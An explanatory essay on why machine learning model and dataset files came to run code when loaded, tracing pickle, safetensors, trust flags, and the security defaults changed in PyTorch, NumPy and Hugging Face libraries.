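# Why machine learning tools came to run code bundled with data

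## How opening a data file can run a program

People who build machine learning systems usually start from a model that someone else has trained or a dataset that someone else has collected. For years, many of these downloads included program code that ran on the user's computer when they opened the file. Nobody expects a photograph to do this, but it was ordinary practice in machine learning, and parts of it remain so.

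Most of the sharing goes through hubs, public sites where anyone can download a model or dataset by name. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). The user names the model in a line or two of Python, and a library function called the loader downloads the files and turns them into objects in memory.

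### What the files hold

A trained model consists of an architecture, which is the calculations it performs, and weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and uses in those calculations. In *GGUF, the long way around*, Boykis trains a model with only two weights to predict how many jars of hazelnut spread a workshop will make from the day's hours of sunshine. The architecture is "multiply by one number, then add another". After training, the two numbers are 1.5441 and 1.3291, so the model predicts about nine jars for five hours of sun. A large language model has the same two parts but far more weights. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes.

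A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Engineers save checkpoints periodically during a long training run so that they do not lose the whole run if the hardware fails. A checkpoint often includes whatever else the program needs to resume, such as the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and its position in the data. A dataset is the collection of examples a model learns from. The hazelnut model's dataset is a few columns of figures, while other models learn from millions of web pages or labeled photographs.

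While a program runs, a model exists in memory as a web of objects that only that program can use. Serialization writes those objects to a file as a sequence of bytes, and deserialization rebuilds them from the file. The file must therefore contain enough information for the loader to rebuild the objects, either by describing them or by listing the steps for making them.

The data-code boundary separates bytes that a program only reads from bytes that it runs as instructions.

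### One table, two formats

A table with two rows and two columns, holding the 32-bit numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, takes 16 bytes, four for each number.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, is a data-only format: it can hold values and labels but no instructions. *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the format's software library, gives the whole layout in a few lines. The first 8 bytes hold a number, the length of the header. Then comes the header itself, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. The rest of the file is raw numbers. For this table the header could be:

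```
{"table":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

That is 61 characters, so the first 8 bytes hold the number 61, and the file comes to 8 + 61 + 16 = 85 bytes. The format lets a writer pad the header with spaces, so a real file may be slightly longer. To open the file, a loader reads 61 from the first 8 bytes, then parses the next 61 bytes as JSON. The JSON entry describes 32-bit numbers in a two-by-two shape, starting at position 0 after the header and ending at position 16. The loader finishes by copying those 16 bytes into memory. It never looks up a function by a name it read from the file.

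A malformed safetensors file can still trigger bugs in a badly written loader, which is why the format has limits such as the 100-megabyte cap on headers listed on PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. Three AI organisations, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, paid for an outside audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run code. All three sponsors wanted a good result, but auditors are less likely to miss a flaw in a format this small.

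A file in pickle, Python's built-in format, is instead a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine, a program inside Python that carries out simple steps one at a time and keeps unfinished results in a pile called a stack. When the machine stops, the item on top of the stack is the loaded object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this machine in some detail. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning pickled models, describes most pickle instructions as routine steps in rebuilding an object. In an example on Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page, a short sentence is pickled into five instructions, none of which calls a function. They amount to: note the format version, note the length, put the text on the stack, store it for later use, and stop.

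A table of numbers in PyTorch, the most widely used library for developing models, is a different matter. PyTorch calls such a table a tensor, and pickle has no instruction for "tensor". Boykis pickled the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 as a single column and printed the result, which runs to 409 bytes. For the square table only a few small numbers recording the shape would change. Carrying out the file goes like this:

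1. Import a PyTorch module and fetch from it a function called `_rebuild_tensor_v2`.
2. Import a second PyTorch module and fetch `_load_from_bytes`.
3. Put a block of 259 bytes on the pile and call `_load_from_bytes` on it. The last 16 bytes of the block are the four numbers, exactly as in the safetensors file.
4. Add the table's starting position, its shape, the spacing of its rows and columns, and one yes-or-no setting.
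5. Fetch Python's `OrderedDict` and call it, which makes an empty dictionary.
6. Call `_rebuild_tensor_v2` with everything gathered so far. Out comes the tensor.

All three functions are harmless, and all three calls are necessary. But to open this file, a loader needs Python and PyTorch, and it has to import and call whatever the file names. *Pickle's nine flaws* (Batchelder, 2020) explains that pickles contain the names of functions already on the reader's machine, rather than code. An ordinary pickle loader calls any function it can find under the name it is given, without checking whether it is safe. The manual for Python's *pickle* module therefore has a warning near the top: "Only unpickle data you trust."

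PyTorch's own save function separates the numbers from the instructions more neatly than Boykis's example does. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes an archive that keeps the raw numbers in their own folder and the pickled instructions for reassembling them in a separate file, `data.pkl`. Loading the archive still involves carrying out those instructions. Since version 2.6, the loader has by default blocked any function outside a short approved list. This limits what the instructions can do, but the file still holds instructions to run rather than a description of the data.

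Python also includes a tool, pickletools, that lists the instructions in a pickle without running them. The ordinary pickle loader runs those same instructions. Whether a file is data or a program therefore depends on what the software opening it does with it, and can't be determined from the file alone.

### What the instructions buy

Using 409 bytes to store 16 is wasteful for a bare table of numbers, but pickle can also store many other kinds of data.

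A descriptive format can store only what its designers provided for. Safetensors stores tensors and a few text notes, and JSON stores some of Python's basic types but no custom ones. Pickle can store nearly anything, because anyone who creates a new kind of object can also write a function that rebuilds it, and a pickle can call that function by name. Pickle is far older than PyTorch and had no built-in support for tensors, so PyTorch's developers wrote `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, a function that a pickle can call to rebuild a tensor.

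The person saving the file has no work to do either. Batchelder points out that pickle needs no schema, meaning no advance description of what the file will contain. It saves an object along with everything the object refers to, including connections that simpler formats lose. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9, and a second consists of every other number (2, 4, 6, 8) and shares the first one's memory. After both are saved and loaded, doubling the second tensor also changes the first, to 1, 4, 3, 8, 5, 12, 7, 16, 9, because the two still share memory. JSON cannot represent this kind of sharing.

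With pickle, a researcher could usually save an entire half-finished experiment, custom parts included, with one command, though there are exceptions, such as open files. With safetensors, the researcher can save the weights but has to store everything else separately. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, regard this as a real limitation that may put developers off the format, since safetensors leaves out even the model's architecture.

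That omission affects security as well as convenience. Weights are useless without the calculations they belong to, so if the weights file cannot store the architecture, the architecture has to come from somewhere else.

### Scripts and settings

The code that defines a model's architecture usually comes from a library the user has already installed. Hugging Face's transformers library contains the code for many known architectures, and the loader picks the right one. But installed libraries don't yet include new designs. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of researchers who devise a new positional encoding, the part of a language model that keeps track of word order. Unless the researchers release the Python code along with the weights, every user must rebuild the design by hand.

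So the inventors put the code in the same repository, and the loader downloads and runs it. This is the second way to bundle code with data, as a script beside the file. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese language model, has been distributed this way, with a Python file in its repository that defines the model's configuration. Datasets have also come with loading scripts, which prepare the raw files for use.

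Users of the hub normally have to turn on a trust flag before the loader will run code from a repository. In the transformers library, this setting is called `trust_remote_code`. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, it is off by default, and users should turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. They can read the code because it is ordinary Python text, whereas a pickle is a binary file that people can't read by eye. But the author can change the code after someone has read it, so Hugging Face's *Loading models* guide suggests fixing the download to a specific revision.

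A script bundled with a model also brings in entirely new code, whereas a pickle can only name functions the machine already has. Storing the weights in a data-only format such as safetensors doesn't protect against this, because the script next to them can still do whatever its author wrote it to do.

Configuration files are the third way, and the easiest to overlook. Machine learning projects keep their settings in text files, and some tools let those settings name the code to run. Hydra, a widely used configuration library, gives this example in its manual:

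```
optimizer:
  _target_: my_app.Optimizer
  algo: SGD
  lr: 0.01
```

The last two lines are plain settings, a training method and the size of its steps. The line beginning `_target_` names code to call. When a program passes these lines to Hydra's `instantiate` function, Hydra imports `my_app`, finds `Optimizer` in it, and calls it with the two settings. A researcher can then swap one optimizer for another by editing a line of text, which is useful when running dozens of variants of an experiment. Pickle also looks up a name and calls it, but here the name is in a file that most people would take for a list of preferences.

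The toolmakers acknowledge this risk. NVIDIA's *YAML Configuration* guide, for a training library with the same feature, advises users to "treat a configuration file as code", and adds that importing a Python module is enough to run some of its code. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* page acknowledges that an untrusted configuration can select code to execute. Version 1.3 of Hydra blocks some known dangerous targets, but its developers warn against relying on the blocklist as a security boundary. Version 1.4 lets a program's author list the permitted functions instead. The danger arises when a downloaded model comes with settings written by a stranger. In January 2026 Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported that research libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple had loaded configurations from downloaded models in a way that could run arbitrary code.

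### Whose permissions the code has

Code that a loader runs could do little harm if it were isolated from the rest of the computer, as a web page's scripts are in a browser, but by default it is not. An operating system decides what a program may do mainly by which user started it, and the loaded code runs inside the user's own process. Siddiq and colleagues speak of "full system privileges", which is a bit strong, because an ordinary account cannot do everything an administrator's can. But code running from an ordinary account can typically read the researcher's unpublished data and saved passwords for cloud services, and overwrite the checkpoints from last week's training run.

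An older security policy for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, describes the same risk in a format unrelated to pickle. TensorFlow stores a model as a graph of operations, and running the graph may read and write files, send data over the network or start other programs, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. The policy recommends running untrusted models only inside a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. A newer version equates using an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

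PyTorch's security policy has nearly the same line, "Pytorch models are programs", in its section on using PyTorch securely. The maintainers say they do not consider anything in that section a vulnerability in PyTorch. In their view, if a downloaded model does damage by running the code it came with, the software has worked as designed, and the user chose to run that code.

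## Release notes and manuals: how pickle became the way to save models

PyTorch's developers adopted from Python the idea that opening a file may run code, as the developers of other scientific Python libraries had done before them. Manuals and release notes are fairly good records of the steps, because they are dated and often give reasons for changes. They are much weaker evidence about users, since a warning in a manual proves that its author knew of a danger, but not that the people calling the function had read it.

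### Pickle before PyTorch

Python has included the pickle module since the mid-1990s. It lets programmers save objects between runs of a program, or pass them to another Python program, without designing a file format for each type of object.

Early versions of pickle's loader refused to call a function unless someone had marked it as safe. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, and Tim Peters removed this check when they revised the format in 2003. They wrote that nobody had ever done the audit needed to show the check worked, and that bugs in the existing code made it easy to get around. They thought people were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting an untested protection. From then on, the main protection was a warning in the manual.

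NumPy, the library that most scientific Python programs use for tables of numbers, got its own file format a few years later. A NumPy file of plain numbers is a short header followed by the raw values, much like safetensors, and doesn't use pickle. But a NumPy array can also hold arbitrary Python objects, such as lists of different lengths, and the designers used pickle to store those. One function, `np.load`, opened both kinds of file, and for years it unpickled these objects automatically.

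Saving models was harder for scikit-learn, a library of older machine learning methods such as decision trees. A trained scikit-learn model is a Python object whose contents depend on the method, so a decision tree stores very different data from a linear model. Instead of designing a format for each method, the developers advised users to pickle the object or save it with joblib, a companion library that builds on pickle and stores large NumPy arrays more efficiently. Next to this advice, they warned about untrusted files, as joblib's manual also does, and said that a model saved under one release of scikit-learn might not work properly under another. Researchers who reopened only their own files had more reason to worry about incompatible releases than about untrusted files.

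### torch.save and torch.load

By the time PyTorch appeared in early 2017, this was established practice. Its `torch.save` function writes an object to a file and `torch.load` reads it back, both using pickle by default. According to PyTorch's manual, the benefit is that users can save several tensors at once inside ordinary Python lists and dictionaries. In 2020 the developers moved the raw numbers out of the pickle and into the archive layout that PyTorch still uses, but kept pickle for everything else.

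There are two usual ways to save a model:

```
torch.save(model, "model.pt")
torch.save(model.state_dict(), "weights.pt")
```

The first line pickles the whole model object. The file contains the name of the model's Python class but not the class's code, so it stops loading if the researcher renames or moves the class. The second line saves only the state dict, a dictionary that matches names to tensors. The manual's example is a batch normalization layer, which rescales the values passing through a network. Its state dict holds a weight, a bias, a running mean, a running variance and a count of the batches processed. To load this second file, the researcher builds the model from its code and then copies the tensors in.

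PyTorch's developers recommend the second way "for compatibility reasons". They don't mention security there, but the advice later mattered a good deal for it, because rebuilding a state dict takes only a handful of functions, and a loader designed for state dicts can block all others.

PyTorch's developers warned about pickle in an older edition of the manual, describing it as "known to be insecure" and advising users to load only data they trust. The warning comes after the full list of the function's parameters, so a reader who only wanted the function's name might never have reached it.

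### NumPy changes its default

NumPy was the first of these libraries to move away from pickle, and it did so under outside pressure. In January 2019 a user opened an issue on NumPy's public tracker, pointing out that `np.load` would run commands from a malicious file. The behavior also received a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws.

Several people in the discussion objected to the word "vulnerability". One wrote, "It's working as documented and designed." Another called the CVE "largely bogus", but agreed that a safer default would have been better from the start and attributed the existing one to "historical reasons". The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2019-6446*, is still labeled "Disputed" because people may legitimately want to load pickled arrays from a source they trust. One commenter, who had used NumPy for a few years,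 wanted a "Big Red Warning" in the manual, and the developers added a warning about pickle.

Nobody in the thread defended the old default as the better one. The worry was that changing it would break things for what one participant called "all those scientists just sharing some data in the lab". The same participant proposed showing a warning for a release or two before changing the default. The person who packaged NumPy for Fedora, a version of Linux, asked how to deal with the CVE. Someone replied that once a CVE number exists, Linux distributors have to act on it to satisfy their customers, whether or not there is a bug.

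NumPy rejected the gentler option. Harris, in *NumPy 1.16.3 release*, announced the new default in April 2019, about three months after the issue opened, and listed it among the bug fixes. In the release notes, NumPy gives the CVE as the reason and describes the change as the most noticeable in the release. Deliberately breaking compatibility is odd in a minor release. NumPy probably did so because the 1.16 series was the last to support Python 2.7, and anyone staying on that version would otherwise never have received the safer default.

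Since then, `np.load` has refused pickled arrays unless the user sets `allow_pickle=True`. The change broke some existing programs, including a function in Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, that loads a well-known set of film reviews for beginners' exercises. Keras's developers fixed the function by setting `allow_pickle=True`. That was reasonable for a file they supplied themselves, but it meant the function accepted pickled data just as it had before.

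### PyTorch reverses its own default

PyTorch's change took much longer. Version 1.13, released in October 2022, added a `weights_only` option to `torch.load`, which was off by default. The commit message, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, gives security as the reason.

With the option on, PyTorch still carries out the instructions in the pickle, but with a different loader. Where the ordinary loader would import any function the file names, the restricted loader imports nothing. It looks up the name in a fixed dictionary inside PyTorch and, if the name isn't there, stops with an error. The comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, as shipped with version 1.13.1, describe what the dictionary contained:

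- PyTorch's own types, such as tensors, their storage and their shapes
- the functions that rebuild tensors
- `Parameter`, the kind of tensor that training adjusts
- Python's `OrderedDict`

The loader also limits two instructions that don't name functions. The instruction that adds items to a list now works only on a genuine list, and the one that fills in an object's contents works only on tensors, parameters and `OrderedDict`. These limits matter because a Python class can define its own code for extending an object or filling in its contents.

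Boykis's pickled table calls three functions. Two of them, `_rebuild_tensor_v2` and `OrderedDict`, are in the restricted loader's dictionary, but the third, `_load_from_bytes`, is not on the list in those comments. Files written by `torch.save` don't need that function because they store the raw numbers separately.

PyTorch's developers had in effect brought back the kind of check that van Rossum and Peters removed from Python in 2003. Unlike the old check, which had to handle anything a Python programmer might want to pickle, the new one only has to handle dictionaries of tensors and a few plain types, so its approved list is short enough for someone to review.

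For almost two years after that, nothing changed for users who didn't know about the option. In July 2024, PyTorch released version 2.4, which showed a warning whenever a program called `torch.load` without choosing a setting, according to the release notes (PyTorch, 2024). The warning, whose text is in PyTorch's *Add warning for weights_only (#129239)*, said that a future release would turn the restricted mode on by default and recommended that users start turning it on themselves for any file they did not fully control.

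That future release was version 2.6, in January 2025. PyTorch (2025) described the new default as "an important security improvement measure" and acknowledged that it would break existing code. A PyTorch maintainer, mikaylagawarecki, had given the fullest explanation the previous November in *BC-Breaking Change* (BC stands for backward compatibility). The post calls the old default "inherently unsafe" and cites a recent example, the sabotage of model training at ByteDance, which was carried out partly through checkpoints. That case can't have prompted the change, though, because the warning in version 2.4 had announced the change months before the case became public.

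#### What stopped loading

State dicts of ordinary tensors still loaded as before. Files that contained a whole pickled model, saved in the first of the two ways above, failed to load, and the maintainer advised turning the restriction off for those. For checkpoints with extra contents, such as NumPy arrays or customized tensors, users could keep the restriction and approve the additional functions by name.

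Approving names can be fiddly. PyTorch provides a tool that lists every unapproved function or class a checkpoint refers to, but it reads the file without running it, so it misses types that are created only during loading. A user with NumPy data in a checkpoint may therefore approve everything on the list and still get an error about the array's number type. The name to approve for that type also depends on whether the installed NumPy is older than version 1.25.

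When the restricted loader rejects a file, the error message lists two options. The first is to rerun `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but may run arbitrary code. The second is to approve the blocked function. According to the message, users should do either only if they trust the file's source. This information is accurate, and it would be hard to write a helpful message without it. But the quickest fix is listed first, and a user whose file won't open probably wants to get back to work.

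People who can't edit the code that calls `torch.load` can instead set one of two environment variables. One imposes the restricted mode on every call, and the other restores the old behavior for any call that doesn't specify a mode.

#### Two libraries, two routes

NumPy had set a precedent more than five years earlier, but it isn't mentioned in the commit message that added `weights_only`, the maintainer's announcement, or the 2.6 release post. The developers may well have known about it, since NumPy is so widely used in machine learning.

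PyTorch's developers could not have copied NumPy's solution, which was to refuse pickles altogether. Most NumPy files contain no pickle, so most NumPy users would never notice the change. But every file that `torch.save` writes in the usual way includes a pickle, even if it holds only weights. Refusing pickles would have made every existing checkpoint unreadable, so PyTorch's developers had to write a second loader and then wait while users and other libraries adjusted. This partly explains why NumPy's change took three months and PyTorch's took more than two years, although NumPy's developers also had a CVE to make the change more urgent.

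PyTorch's approach leaves more risk. According to its manual, the restricted mode does not stop a file from exhausting the computer's resources, and the developers try to prevent memory corruption but can't rule it out. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* describes such a case. In versions before 2.10, a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory even with the restriction on, and could potentially run code that way. The flaw lends some support to Van Rossum and Peters's concern in 2003 about trusting a check that no one had proved sound.

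PyTorch's developers made the restricted mode the default for *torch.load* but kept the warning. The current manual entry still includes the sentence "Never load data from an untrusted source," now near the top, above the parameters.

PyTorch also uses pickle when a model trains on many machines at once and the processes send each other Python objects. In version 2.14, PyTorch (2026) made the restricted `weights_only` mode available for these exchanges too, saying it can improve the security of a training cluster. The exchanges don't involve downloaded files, so a user could store every model in safetensors and still rely on pickle when the machines exchange objects this way.

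### TensorFlow, JAX and Keras

Other machine learning libraries made little use of pickle. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and meant trained models to run on servers and phones, often inside C++ or Java programs that had no Python to unpickle files. TensorFlow therefore stored a model's graph of operations as a protocol buffer, a Google format in which developers declare in advance what fields a file may contain, and kept the weights in separate files of plain arrays.

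A TensorFlow model is still a program, as the library's security policy states. Its graph can call the operations that TensorFlow provides, whereas a pickle opened by the ordinary loader can call any Python function on the machine.

Keras, which most people used together with TensorFlow, again allowed model files to carry code, for the sake of convenience. Its Lambda layer lets a user put any small Python function into a network, for instance to rescale an input. When the user saved the model, Keras put the function's compiled Python code in the model file. A Keras model from a stranger could therefore include entirely new code, which even a pickle doesn't normally contain. In 2023 Keras's developers introduced a safe mode, on by default, that refuses to load such functions, but it applied only to their newer file format.

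In JAX, a later library from Google, a model is usually a set of functions plus a nested dictionary of arrays that the functions take as input. Only the arrays need saving, and companion libraries such as Flax and Orbax save them without pickle. PyTorch's state dict separates arrays from code in much the same way, but PyTorch's developers only recommended it, and users could ignore the recommendation.

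JAX users can still pickle their arrays. xAI's Grok-1 model, released in 2024, ran on JAX, and the code published with it loaded the weights with pickle. I don't think habit fully explains why people save models with pickle, but it surely explains cases like this one, where a plainer format could have held everything in the file.

### Safetensors and the PyTorch Foundation

In 2022, PyTorch added its restricted loader and Hugging Face released safetensors, both to address the danger of model files that could run code when loaded. PyTorch kept the old file format but limited what those files could make the loader do, which helped people who already had years of checkpoints. Safetensors was a new format that contained no instructions for the loader to carry out, but it helped only after people had converted their models.

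Hugging Face explained why it created safetensors in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Pickle-based formats dominated at the time, and opening a shared model could run malicious code. The company says this risk was acceptable while the field was small but became unacceptable as sharing open models became central to how people worked. Hugging Face wrote this account years after creating the format, so it may make the decision seem tidier than it was.

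According to the same post, safetensors can also map weights straight from disk into memory, and a program can read a single tensor without loading the rest of the checkpoint. This saves a lot of waiting when the file is many gigabytes. Some users probably switched for speed rather than for security, but the announcements don't show how many.

The outside audit in 2023 allowed Hugging Face to make safetensors its default. The company now describes it as the standard format for distributing models on its hub and elsewhere. On April 8, 2026, it handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, the part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation that also hosts PyTorch. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the repository, and other companies can help govern the project, but Hugging Face's two main maintainers still lead the daily work. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors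 as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026), Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face call the move a step toward "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default".

PyTorch has not got that far yet. Its support for safetensors has grown piece by piece:

- In 2025, version 2.8 of PyTorch added safetensors support to distributed checkpointing, the system that saves a model spread across many machines. The release notes list it as unstable.
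- In July 2026, with version 2.13, PyTorch made `torch.load` recognize and open safetensors files by itself. Users had previously needed a separate library. This feature also has an "API Unstable" label, meaning that the way programs call it may still change.

Both additions are useful, and the second removes a small reason for sticking with the old format. But `torch.save` still uses pickle by default, according to the manual for version 2.13. A researcher who follows the standard steps for saving a model will produce another pickle, and anyone who wants to open it will need a loader that carries out the instructions in the file. On its project page for safetensors, PyTorch describes the format as a replacement for "the unsafe pickle format". Hugging Face wrote in April that it was working with PyTorch's developers so that safetensors "may be used" inside PyTorch to store models, but gave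 no date.

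## Release notes and manuals: how shared datasets and models came to carry scripts

Pickle files contain instructions as a side effect of how Python saves objects, whereas authors deliberately publish Python scripts with their model weights and data. Developers designed loaders to fetch and run these scripts, and usually documented their reasons.

### PyTorch Hub

In June 2019, PyTorch's developers launched PyTorch Hub, a way to publish trained models through GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code. The author of a model adds one file, `hubconf.py`, to the model's repository. It lists the other software the model needs and has a function for each model on offer. Anyone can then load a model with a single command, such as this one for a network that marks out the objects in a picture:

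```
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'deeplabv3_resnet101', pretrained=True)
```

PyTorch's `torch.hub.load` command downloads a repository, runs its `hubconf.py`, and calls the function whose name matches the requested model. That function builds the model and normally fetches its weights, which the author may store anywhere.

PyTorch (2019) presented this as a way to make research easier to reproduce. Many researchers already published code and weights with their papers, but readers still had to work out several steps before they could run anything. PyTorch also advertised "the freshest available models". With one extra setting, the loader fetches the author's newest code, so authors don't have to keep publishing packaged releases.

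That feature looks worse for security, since the user runs whatever the author, or someone with the author's password, uploaded last. PyTorch's staff reviewed submissions to the Hub's web page for usefulness rather than security, and reserved the right to reject "low-quality models". But `torch.hub.load` accepts any public GitHub repository, whether or not the page lists it.

Three years later, in version 1.12 (June 2022), PyTorch's developers added a flag, `trust_repo`, that lets the loader ask for consent. In the message attached to the change, *torch.hub security improvement*, a developer explains that `torch.hub.load` had always assumed that the user trusted the repository. With the flag set to "check", the loader prompts the user before running code from an unfamiliar repository and keeps a list of those the user has approved. The approval covers the repository rather than one version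 of its code, so later changes run without a new prompt.

A user who doesn't set the flag gets only a warning, and the code still runs. PyTorch described this default in its manual as a temporary concession to older programs and wrote that it would end with version 2.0. That version came out in March 2023, but in April 2025 the manual still contained the same sentence, in the future tense.

### Asking for a dataset by name

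Hugging Face was one of PyTorch Hub's first contributors, with a `hubconf.py` for BERT, a language model from Google. In 2020 the company released a dataset loader that also ran authors' code on request. Lhoest, Villanova del Moral and colleagues explain in *Datasets* (2021) that the loader started as a copy of Google's TensorFlow Datasets library, which its developers then changed heavily.

In TensorFlow Datasets, each dataset has a builder, which is Python code that prepares the data. According to TensorFlow's *Writing custom datasets*, most builders have to download files from the web, and they also divide the examples into splits, such as one for training and one for testing. Google shipped most builders inside the library, so users installed them along with it. Hugging Face kept the design, including the method names. Its early manual, *Writing a dataset loading script*, even required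 script authors to give every example a unique identifier for compatibility with Google's library. But Hugging Face stored each builder as a separate loading script, which its loader fetched when a user first asked for the dataset.

The example in the manuals is SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Under the old design, `load_dataset("squad")` set off these steps:

1. The loader found the script by the dataset's name. Scripts for the official collection, which Hugging Face called canonical datasets, came from the library's GitHub repository. Scripts for everyone else's datasets came from the hub.
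2. The loader looked through the script for references to other code and downloaded that too. As the comments in Hugging Face's *Source code for datasets.load* explain, an author could give the web address of a file, an archive or a GitHub repository.
3. The loader imported the script, which in Python means running it.
4. One method in the script returned a description of the table. Each row would have an identifier, a title, a passage, a question and the answers.
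5. A second method downloaded two JSON files from the SQuAD website and labeled them as the training and validation splits.
6. A third method opened each file, worked down through its articles and paragraphs, and produced one row per question.
7. The library saved the rows as a table on the user's disk and reused that copy from then on.

The library also checked the names and sizes of the downloaded files, their checksums (short fingerprints of a file's contents), and the number of splits and examples, according to Hugging Face's *Build and load*. A mismatch usually meant that the original host had changed the data. None of these checks covered the script, so the library ran it unverified.

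### What the scripts were for

Lhoest and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to use many datasets without learning a new interface for each, and wanted two people who named the same dataset to get the same version. Research groups had published their data in whatever format suited them. SQuAD is nested JSON, while other datasets are plain tables with columns separated by commas or semicolons. Somebody had to write code to convert them all into one kind of table. With loading scripts, a volunteer could write that code once for each dataset, and everyone could use it. By 2021 the library had 681 datasets, and a single public hackathon had drawn 285 contributors, whose knowledge of many languages helped the library expand beyond English.

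The library's loader fetched most raw data from the original authors, so if they took a dataset down, users could no longer get it. Hugging Face made exceptions for a few datasets that needed heavy processing, such as Wikipedia, and hosted prepared versions. Lhoest and colleagues don't state why they left the rest with its owners, but licences were probably part of the reason. Some owners let researchers download a dataset but forbid them to pass on copies. A script avoids this problem because the hub distributes only the steps for fetching the data, and each user obtains it from the owner.

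Scripts also handled subsets and labels. SuperGLUE is a collection of language tests, each with its own web address, columns and names for the possible answers, and its script let users pick a test by name. The script for Wikipedia let them pick a language. Some scripts accepted more detailed requests. In an example from Hugging Face's *Releases*, the user requests translated talks by language pair and year, and the script would assemble that selection on demand.

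At first, anyone who wanted to share a dataset through Hugging Face's library had to write a script, though many datasets didn't need one. By the time the library offered more than 900 datasets, people could instead upload files in a common format such as CSV. Hugging Face said this was more convenient, because writing a script could get in the way and shut out people who weren't programmers. The company added that it was not moving away from scripts, "because they still offer the most flexibility".

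Security doesn't come up there, and Lhoest and colleagues don't discuss the risk of running contributors' code either. This was less careless for the canonical datasets, because their scripts went through the library's own repository, where maintainers could review them. But anyone could upload a community dataset, and the same command loaded both kinds.

### A trust flag from the start in transformers

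Hugging Face (2021) published version 4.11 of the transformers library on September 27 of that year. The release added an experimental feature for loading a model's code from the hub, along with the `trust_remote_code` flag that users had to set before it would work. In *pypi transformers 4.11.0*, Hugging Face warned that the loader would fetch code files and run them on the user's machine. It also "heavily" encouraged users to fix the revision if the code came from someone else.

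The same release notes include sample code for speech recognition that loads SUPERB, a collection of speech tests, with `load_dataset("superb", ...)`. The sample code ran SUPERB's loading script without any flag, although the notes required one for models.

The most likely reason Hugging Face required consent for model code but not for dataset scripts is that the scripts came more than a year earlier. Requiring consent for them would have broken every program that already used one, whereas no program yet loaded model code from the hub.

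### Datasets: warning, consent, removal

The trust flag reached the datasets library in version 2.16, in December 2023. Hugging Face's *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0* lists it under security features. Scripts still ran by default, but users saw a warning about the custom code and where to read it. Hugging Face announced that the next major release would require consent, and offered an environment variable to turn scripts off sooner.

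The same release made many of the scripts unnecessary. Hugging Face had converted existing datasets to Parquet, a data-only format for tables, and stored the copies in a separate branch of each dataset's repository. From version 2.16 the loader used these copies where it could, so most old datasets loaded without running their scripts. This works because a script's only lasting output was a table, which others can load without running the script again.

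In version 2.17 the developers stopped the loader from using the Parquet copies when a user asked for a particular revision. That makes sense, since a copy of the latest data may not match an older revision. But if a dataset had a script, the loader went back to using it for people who followed the usual security advice and fixed the revision.

Hugging Face had meanwhile grown wary of running scripts itself. Its website has a viewer that lets anyone browse a dataset's rows, and if a dataset had a script, the company's servers had to run it first. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, dataset owners asked why their viewer had stopped working, and a staff member replied that "some people were abusing it". Staff offered to make exceptions for datasets with more than 100 likes or downloads. One owner replied that they didn't have that much publicity and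 had been hoping to gain some.

The notes for version 2.17, from February 2024, already list a change stating that the viewer required datasets without scripts. So for some months Hugging Face refused to run unfamiliar scripts on its own servers, while its library, after a warning, would still run one on a user's computer if no Parquet copy was available. The company had much more to lose from a bad script, since its servers handled everybody's datasets, but it is hard to see why users' computers should have had weaker protection.

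In June 2024, Hugging Face removed the default of `trust_remote_code=True` in version 2.20 of its Datasets library, without waiting for the next major release. Users loading a dataset that relied on a script now had to set the flag themselves or get an error. According to the manual page *Create a dataset loading script*, the library did not run scripts by default "for security reasons".

The manuals changed in the same month. Lhoest (2024), in *less script docs*, labeled the sections on scripts "legacy". One guide, which had recommended scripts for giving authors "the most flexibility and control", now described them as "not well supported on Hugging Face", though still helpful in rare cases. By then, authors could convert their datasets with a command that Hugging Face had added in version 2.19. The command proposes a Parquet version to the dataset's owner. The owners of a Chinese speech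 dataset wrote in the forum that network problems in China had kept them from using the command.

In July 2025, with version 4.0, Hugging Face removed scripts from the library altogether, and the trust flag with them.

| Library | Began running downloaded code | Added a trust flag | Required consent by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch.hub (PyTorch) | 2019 | June 2022 | Planned for version 2.0, still not done in April 2025 |
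| transformers | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| datasets | 2020 | December 2023 | June 2024, then removed scripts in July 2025 |

#### What stopped working

Some well-known datasets stopped loading under their usual names. One was CoNLL-2003, a standard test for identifying names of people and places in news text. In the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user typed the command "the basic way I learned" and got an error because the library no longer supports dataset scripts. In a bug report from a Hugging Face collection, another user was following one of the company's own tutorials when SUPERB failed in the same way.

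Someone in the CoNLL thread suggested loading a converted copy from Lhoest's personal account, which worked. Users of such a copy no longer have to trust a program, though they still have to trust that the rows are right. The other suggestion was to go back to version 3.6 or earlier, which restores the old behavior for every dataset the user loads and leaves out any later fixes.

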